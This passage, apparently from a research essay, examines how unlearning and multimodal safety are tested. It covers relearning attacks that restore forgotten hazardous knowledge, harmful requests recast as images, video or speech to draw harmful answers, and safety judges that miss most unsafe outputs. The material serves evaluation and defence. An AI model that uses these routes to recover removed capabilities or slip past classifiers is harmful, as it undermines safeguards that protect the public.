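- *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that sentences with a similar structure to the forgotten ones restored more than sentences on the same topic. In one case, the on-topic sentences restored nothing.
- In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 training steps on general Wikipedia text returned models unlearned with earlier methods to their original scores on questions about hazardous biology. The study's own method, K-FADE, resisted the Wikipedia text better but failed against related documents.
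- Retraining the vision-language models on up to 1,000 unrelated pictures did not bring back the forgotten faces. It did make the models worse at naming the people they were supposed to keep, so general damage may have hidden some of the recovery.

A strong score before retraining does not guarantee that a capability was removed. The method in *BLADE* (2026) nearly eliminated leakage about fictional authors, scoring 0.01 on a scale that seems to run to 2, compared with 1.23 for NPO. But its performance deteriorated after one pass of retraining on the forgotten data.

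### A model that never learned the material

The best yardstick is a model trained without the material in the first place. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep biology out of them. They then retrained each on biology articles and counted the tokens it needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. This suggests a simple ratio:

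relearning ratio = tokens the changed model needs / tokens a model that never had the material needs

A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens to relearn biology, while a model trained without biology or related subjects such as medicine and chemistry needed 92 million to learn it. The ratio of the two is 0.14. It would be about 1 if unlearning had removed everything that helps with relearning biology.

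The study's own method, SGTM, reached that level, also needing 92 million tokens. During the original training, training on articles labelled as biology could update only a small set of reserved neurons and attention heads, which the researchers set to zero afterwards. SGTM therefore can't be applied to a model that has already been trained.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering training data was up to ten times as robust as the unlearning method RMU in models of 1.8 billion parameters, and that the gap widened as models grew.

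Slow relearning can come from an obstacle to learning as well as from an absence of knowledge, so a ratio above 1 would not prove an even more complete removal. *DETER* (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge during the original training, and the resulting models were harder to retrain than models that had never seen the material.

"Cheaply" also needs to be defined with a number. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial retraining, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. The researchers still consider this modest, because anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, possibly costing tens of thousands of dollars.

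This matters less when the developer keeps control of the weights. A company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model can reapply the unlearning afterwards, as *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests for K-FADE, but a developer that publishes the weights can't do so for copies that other people fine-tune.

All these relearning experiments used only text, except for the work on photographs. For a multimodal model, a tester would also need to retrain with one type of input and test with another, because retraining on written facts about a person might restore the model's answers to questions about photographs of that person.

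### A grid of inputs and questions

A tester needs to vary the input systematically to support the second and third claims. The rows below use the question about Taylor Swift's birthplace.

| Presentation | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | "Where was Taylor Swift born?" | The baseline |
| Typed, with a blank image or silent clip | The same question | The effect of any attachment |
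| Typographic image | The question as a picture | Reading the name from pixels |
| Photograph | Her picture with "Where was this person born?" | Recognition without the name |
| Speech | The full question read aloud | The name as sound |
| Photograph and speech | Her picture with a spoken "Where was she born?" | No written words at all |
| Switch mid-conversation | Her picture with "Who is this?", then a typed "Where was she born?" | An answer that depends on an earlier input |

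In the last row, the model may write her name itself in its first reply. The name is then in the conversation as text before the second question, which could trigger a text-based edit that the photograph alone would not.

The tester should ask each question directly, in paraphrase and as a multi-step question, such as which state the person's birthplace is in. That makes 21 cells, or 63 if the researcher is comparing changes made with text, images and speech. UNLINK-VL fills 12 of the 63 by making changes in both text and photographs and testing each change in both, with all three types of question. For harmful requests, the same rows work with a dangerous object in place of the person, and the multi-step questions can ask for parts of the procedure separately.

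### Controls that make a cell meaningful

A wrong answer counts as forgetting only if the original model answered the same question correctly in the same form. One correct answer is weak evidence that the original model knew the answer, because a model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. The original model should therefore have to answer several versions of the question correctly.

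Testers must also check that the changed model understands the input. For speech and typographic images, they can ask it for a transcript. Photographs of people are harder to check because unlearning may have destroyed the model's ability to recognise the person, as seems to have happened in one of Guang and colleagues' tasks. Testers can check whether the model still recognises the person by asking about a fact it was supposed to keep about them.

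The tester can check whether a question's text gives away the answer by removing the picture or replacing it with an unrelated one. If the model does just as well, that cell does not test pictures. VLSBench was built to exclude such leaks for harmful requests. Factual questions can leak too. "Which Pennsylvania town was this singer born in?" narrows the answer to towns in one state.

Where possible, the tester should also compare the result with a model retrained without the facts. In Liu's speech experiment, the retrained model still gave 0.7% of the private details, so zero was not a realistic target. If retraining is too expensive, the tester can instead ask similar questions about invented people to measure how often the model guesses correctly without any knowledge.

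### One request in 24 forms

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison across input types. It turns each of 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench into 24 versions, for a total of 23,328 tests. Four versions present the whole request in a single form (text, image, video or speech). The other 20 put the harmful phrase in an image, video or recording, sometimes with added noise, and give the rest as text. In 12 of those 20, the phrase appears in both the audio and the visuals.

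Like Aloufi and colleagues, Pan and colleagues score only the requests that the tested model understood. Let A be the share of these that got a harmful answer and R the share that the model refused. (The printed formula for A counts safe answers, apparently by mistake.) The score for each version is:

safety score = (1 − A)(1 + 0.5R) / 1.5

They then measure how much the scores vary across versions, using their standard deviation σ:

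consistency = e^(−5σ)

If all versions have the same score, σ is 0 and consistency is 1. A standard deviation of 0.1 lowers consistency to 0.61, and 0.2 lowers it to 0.37.

The table shows seven of the ten models. Its first two columns give the share of understood requests that got a harmful answer, first for plain text and then for the version that Pan and colleagues list as the model's weakest.

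| Model | Harmful, typed | Harmful, weakest version | Average safety score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 13.9% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 33.2% | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 17.3% | 30.0% | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| VITA-1.5 | 8.3% | 59.0% | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 9.7% | 50.4% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 15.6% | 78.6% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
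| Unified-IO 2 | 62.4% | 69.0% | 0.28 | 0.81 |

Results on typed requests poorly predicted how models did on the version of a request they handled worst. The two Gemini models tied on text, but Flash gave more than twice as many harmful answers as the other model when tested on its worst version. VITA-1.5 looked safer than Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on text but was far less safe on some pictures. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so their ranking matters less now than the size of the gaps.

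Consistency means little without the safety score beside it. Unified-IO 2 was almost as consistent as Gemini 2.5 Pro because it was unsafe with every form of input. The safety score can also mislead, because a model that never answers harmfully but never explicitly refuses gets only 0.67. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 on generated pictures of the harmful phrase, below the 0.73 for noisy speech, its listed weakest version. But it answered only 5.4% of the picture requests harmfully, compared with 13.9% of the noisy spoken ones. The rate of harmful answers is therefore a better measure of which input is most dangerous.

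The six open models understood fewer than a fifth of the requests written out in a silent video, so Pan and colleagues left out those scores. A report should mark omitted scores like these as untested, because a better model may be able to read the video.

Pan and colleagues also used DPO to train MiniCPM-o on HH-Harmless, a text-only safety dataset. Harmful answers fell from 15.6% to 5.7% for typed requests, but only from 62.3% to 40.5% when a picture contained the harmful phrase in writing. Training on VLGuard's images and text lowered them to 5.6% for typed requests and 13.6% for phrases in pictures. Training the two Qwen2.5-Omni models on the benchmark's own 972 requests in text raised the average safety score for inputs with both sound and vision by only about 2 points.

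### When the judge misses unsafe answers

All these rates depend on how a judge scores the answers. Balaji and colleagues asked three people to label answers without telling them which model had written each answer or how the software had scored it. Each labelled 250 answers, including 175 that all three labelled, and they agreed well on which were unsafe (Fleiss' kappa 0.77).

Llama Guard 4 missed 49% of the answers that people judged unsafe, and 74% of those given after unlearning. Unlearned models often complied only partly, in ways the classifier didn't flag. Counting refusal phrases missed fewer unsafe answers, 28%, but 31% of the answers it flagged were not unsafe. The reviewers also found 12 answers that refused but leaked some harmful information, a category neither automatic method could record.

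The change in the miss rate is a particular problem for before-and-after comparisons. If a classifier catches 52% of unsafe answers before unlearning and 26% afterwards, the measured rate of unsafe answers will halve even if the model is as unsafe as before. People did confirm a real improvement in this study, with unsafe answers down by 36 percentage points. But the sample was small, and the 74% miss rate after unlearning is only a rough estimate.

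If false alarms are rare, a tester can correct for missed answers:

true unsafe rate ≈ measured rate / share of unsafe answers that the judge catches

If a judge catches 26% of the cases it should detect, a measured rate of 1% implies a true rate of nearly 4%. This correction requires human labels of the changed model's outputs, because labels of the original model's outputs would overstate the share that the judge catches.

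A judge can have high overall accuracy and still miss many unsafe answers. Pan and colleagues' judge agreed with three people on 94% to 96% of safety labels in a sample of 600. But if 5% of answers are unsafe, a judge that labels every answer safe is right 95% of the time. A report should therefore give the share of unsafe answers that the judge identified.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose that a model fails on a share p of some kind of input. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

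p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The table shows what can be concluded from a run with no detected failures, first with a perfect judge and then with one that catches 26% of failures.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound, perfect judge | Upper bound, judge that catches 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 19% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 11% |
| 972 | 0.31% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.38% |

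100 tests without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 3%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. One failure in 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

These figures are for one cell of the grid. Running 3,000 tests in each of 21 cells takes 63,000 tests, and each bound still has a 5% risk of being too low. To be 95% confident in all 21 bounds at once, the tester needs about 6,000 tests per cell, or roughly 127,000 altogether.

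The tests also have to be independent. After CrossInf, InstructBLIP gave no unsafe answers to the 72 typed questions of Balaji and colleagues. If the questions were independent, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe answers would be 4%. But the set has six questions on each of 12 topics. If a model that refuses one question on a topic always refuses the other five, there are only 12 independent tests, and the bound is 22%. The correct bound is probably between the two. Similarly, 24 versions of one request in *Omni-SafetyBench* are not 24 separate samples of harmful requests.

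A larger sample cannot make up for a missing type of input. A bound on the failure rate assumes that the tester draws at random from the inputs that the claim covers. Three thousand typed questions give no bound for photographs, because none of them could have exposed a failure on a photograph. Pooling results for text and photographs can also hide failures on photographs. If photographs make up 1% of a test set and the model fails on 10% of them but never on text, its overall failure rate is 0.1%.

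An attacker who finds a form of input that works will keep using it instead of choosing inputs at random. Even an attacker who hasn't found one has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts if the failure rate is 0.1%.

### What system cards and the EU code ask for

OpenAI comes close to this kind of reporting in parts of its system card for GPT-6 Astra. For a fixed set of jailbreaks, the card gives 95% confidence intervals, and half of the prompts come from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use for training. For attacks over several turns, it reports how often the model avoids unsafe help in all n attempts, so a single success by the attacker counts as a failure. OpenAI ran both tests without the production safeguards. The descriptions of these tests do not mention images, which the card covers in a separate test of safe responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*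 also has a separate section on vision. The Astra card does not show whether the results for repeated attacks apply to images.

Anthropic's cards give less detail on harmful images, and only some developers of voice models publish safety scores for speech, as earlier sections described.

In the European Union, the relevant document is the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), one of three chapters in a code of practice for general-purpose AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only models with "systemic risk". Its signatories agree to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The code's Transparency chapter applies to all providers of general-purpose models, according to the European Commission, but it deals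 with documentation.

The most relevant rule is in Appendix 3.2, which covers testing. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires signatories to bring out a model's capabilities in ways that match both the skills of likely attackers and the model's expected use. The summary's examples include fine-tuning, tools and extra computing time when the model is run, but not images or speech.

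Still, a company that sells a voice assistant could hardly claim that tests of typed requests alone match the product's expected use. The rule also covers relearning tests because it mentions fine-tuning. But a general duty to match expected use lets each provider choose the input types and the number of tests, and does not by itself produce results that outsiders can compare.

### When full coverage is impractical

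There are strong arguments against requiring the whole grid. Its 21 cells cover only one language, one voice and one style of picture. With seven languages, and five voices for the spoken rows, there would be hundreds of cells, and every new product feature would add more. Checking answers by hand is slow, and relearning tests for dangerous subjects require someone to assemble the data that the developer wants to keep out of circulation. Conversations can also mix inputs in any order, so no finite list of tests can cover them all.

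Much of this objection applies to setting precise bounds on failure rates, not to a basic screen of every cell. Sixty tests have a 95% chance of exposing any failure rate above about 5%, if the judge recognises the failure. Screening all 63 cells at that level takes 3,780 tests, fewer than a sixth of the number in *Omni-SafetyBench*. The failures in earlier sections were often so common that a handful of tests would have found them. For example, after unlearning by name, Qwen3-VL-8B still answered 71% of questions about photographs correctly. A developer can screen every cell first, then use large samples for the cells that matter most or look weakest.

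Reporting the worst cell and its sample size would also be more useful than reporting an average. MiniCPM-o's safety score averages 0.42 but falls to 0.14 in its worst cell. The worst of many noisy results tends to look worse than it really is, so the developer should test that cell again with new examples before publishing the figure. Conditions that weren't tested could still produce worse results.

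Another option is to claim less. "The model has forgotten these facts" needs evidence that almost nobody has. An experiment can support or refute a narrower claim, such as "In 3,000 direct English questions with photographs, the model gave no correct answers, and we did not test speech." A customer building a voice product can also see from this claim that speech still needs testing.

Finally, a developer can switch off an input that it has not tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists text and images as inputs but not audio, so the grid's spoken rows don't apply to that model. Switching off an input makes the product less useful, and the restriction holds only while the developer controls access, since anyone with a model's weights can reconnect an encoder.

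Converting the input to text is less drastic but introduces its own errors. Pan and colleagues tested a method that, when it detects a harmful answer, replaces pictures and recordings with captions and asks the model again. When the pictures contained the harmful phrase as text, the method cut MiniCPM-o's rate of harmful answers from 62% to 33%, still twice the rate for typed requests.
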